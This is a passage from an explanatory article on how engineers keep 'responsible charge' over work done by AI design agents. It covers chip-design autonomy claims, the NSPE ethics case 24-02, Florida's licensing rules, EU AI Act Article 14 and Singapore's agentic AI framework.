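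The label "L5" suggests less human control than Synopsys describes. Ghazi wrote that engineers must always stay in the loop, but would move from making decisions to validating them at predefined checkpoints. In September a Synopsys manager told Tom's Hardware that people would still define the limits and give the crucial approvals. Teams can reduce these interventions as they gain confidence, which is adaptive autonomy under the customer's control. But according to Tom's Hardware, no chip-software vendor had yet explained when its agents stop retrying and call an engineer.

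Synopsys's competitor Cadence also says it has reached Level 5, on its own scale. Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, is using Cadence's agent for the physical layout of a large, advanced chip and expects productivity to rise by up to five times. Use on a real chip is better evidence of adoption than a demonstration. Nvidia's chief scientist said AI had done in one night a job that used to take eight engineers ten months. He also said Nvidia was still "a long way" from having AI design a whole new graphics processor.

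An engineer who validates such work should pay particular attention to the specification. In the March workflow, agents wrote both the circuit and its tests. If they misread the specification the same way both times, the wrong circuit would pass. Rerunning the tests wouldn't reveal the error, but a test written by someone who had read the specification independently might.

### Responsible charge

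In the United States, a professional engineer who seals a design must have been in responsible charge of it. The national council of state licensing boards publishes a model law that defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. Most states exempt many engineers at manufacturing companies from licensing, so the rule matters most for buildings, bridges, water systems and other work that firms offer to the public. Chip designers and engineers at aircraft manufacturers are usually exempt.

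The National Society of Professional Engineers applied the idea to AI in its ethics case 24-02. The case concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor, now retired, used to review her work. She uses an unfamiliar AI program to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and AI drafting tools to prepare plans for changes to the client's groundwater system. She checks the report's main facts against professional journals but gives the plans only a high-level review. The client then finds that the plans have mismatched dimensions and lack safety features that local rules require.

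The society's ethics board did not object to AI tools as such. It partly accepted the engineer's use of AI for the report because she was qualified to check the content and did so, but it criticised her for entering the client's private information into the program without permission. It found that she had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. It saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. The board's opinions are advisory and can't take away anyone's licence, though state licensing boards apply similar principles.

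Florida's licensing rules describe the required control in more detail. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally, or review and approve proposed decisions before anyone carries them out, including considering alternatives. She must also judge whether recommendations are valid and whether the people making them are qualified. As a test, she should be able to answer questions about the design criteria, methods of analysis and choice of materials in enough detail to show that she made the decisions and knew enough to make them.

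Florida wrote this rule with human assistants in mind. It doesn't forbid an engineer from delegating calculations to an agent, but she can't meet the test by saying that the agent chose the method. The requirement to consider qualifications is harder to apply to an agent, which has no degree or licence. The nearest equivalent is probably a record of tests on similar work, such as the repeated runs at GKN.

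### Reviewing only the finished design

The professional society's position statement on responsible charge requires an engineer to take an active part from conception to completion. Under the statement, reviewing the documents afterwards without having been involved in the design doesn't count as responsible charge. On this view, an engineer who gives an agent a goal and then checks only the final drawings shouldn't seal them, even if she checks them carefully and they are correct.

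An agent may choose the method and the assumptions as well as do the arithmetic, and an engineer who sees only the result may not know that there was a choice. This differs from the other work that engineers have long signed without doing it themselves. A senior engineer may seal a junior colleague's calculations, but she normally tells the colleague which method to use and discusses problems as they come up. Nobody expects her to solve by hand the thousands of equations inside a simulation program, but a verified program gives the same answer to the same input.

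Suppose an agent designs a steel footbridge. Its final calculation shows that the beams can carry the listed loads, and the engineer confirms the arithmetic. But the agent never checked whether people walking in step could make the bridge sway. Even a flawless review of the calculation can miss this, because every number in it is correct. The engineer would be more likely to notice the omission if she had set the design criteria or approved a list of the loads and failure modes before the agent began.

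A late review can be enough if it is thorough. Florida lets an engineer take over another engineer's sealed documents if she can show that she has recreated the original work, including the calculations, research and site visits. By analogy, an engineer who redid all of an agent's reasoning could have the knowledge that responsible charge requires, but she would lose most of the time the agent saved. Under the professional society's wording, she may still not qualify, since she took no part in the original design.

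She doesn't need to approve every tool call, however, since most only open files or convert formats. She needs to take part where the agent makes engineering choices, by setting the criteria, approving the method and assumptions, comparing alternatives, and checking the result by a separate method. Even the GKN engineer who delegated more of the two approved a plan and read the script. If the footbridge designer had worked this way and understood what she approved, she would have had a reasonable claim to responsible charge.

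The same standard can apply to Synopsys's idea of validating decisions at checkpoints, although chip designers rarely need a seal. A checkpoint before the agent settles on a structure could meet Florida's wording, because the engineer approves the decision before it takes effect. If the only checkpoint comes after the agent has finished the drawings, she is again reviewing only the final result.

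### When the EU's human oversight rule applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The oversight measures should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action.

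It applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent that helps engineers design something is usually not one, even if the product is dangerous, because the Act classifies an AI system by what the system itself is for. A system is high-risk mainly if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, or if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products that need an outside assessment.

| Use of the agent | Would Article 14 apply? |
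|---|---|
| Prepares calculations for a bridge, which an engineer checks | Normally not |
| Writes or tests ordinary company software | Normally not |
| Runs as a safety component in the operation of an electricity or water supply | Yes, as a listed use |
| Works inside a lift as a safety component that needs outside assessment | Yes, through product law |
| Monitors and evaluates engineers' performance at work | Generally yes, as a listed use |
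| Works inside an aircraft as a safety component | Not directly; the Act leaves such requirements to aviation law |

If an agent designs a controller and the manufacturer installs only the resulting fixed formula in a lift, the formula probably isn't an AI system, so Article 14 wouldn't cover it. The manufacturer would still have to show under the product rules that the lift is safe. The agent at GKN would also fall outside Article 14, because it prepares an analysis and never becomes part of the engine.

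The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The guidance covers agents in general, including those used in engineering design. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

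For accountability, it recommends that an organisation divide responsibilities clearly among its staff and suppliers. The organisation should also decide when a person must approve the agent's work, for example before an action that is irreversible or has serious consequences, and check regularly that this oversight still works. In a design office, releasing drawings for construction is an obvious point for approval, but the footbridge shows why it shouldn't be the only one.

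The framework is voluntary and doesn't change who may sign a design. A firm could follow all of it and still have an engineer seal work she had too little control over. A sole practitioner who doesn't use the framework may still satisfy her licensing board if she set the criteria, made or approved the decisions herself, and can explain them.
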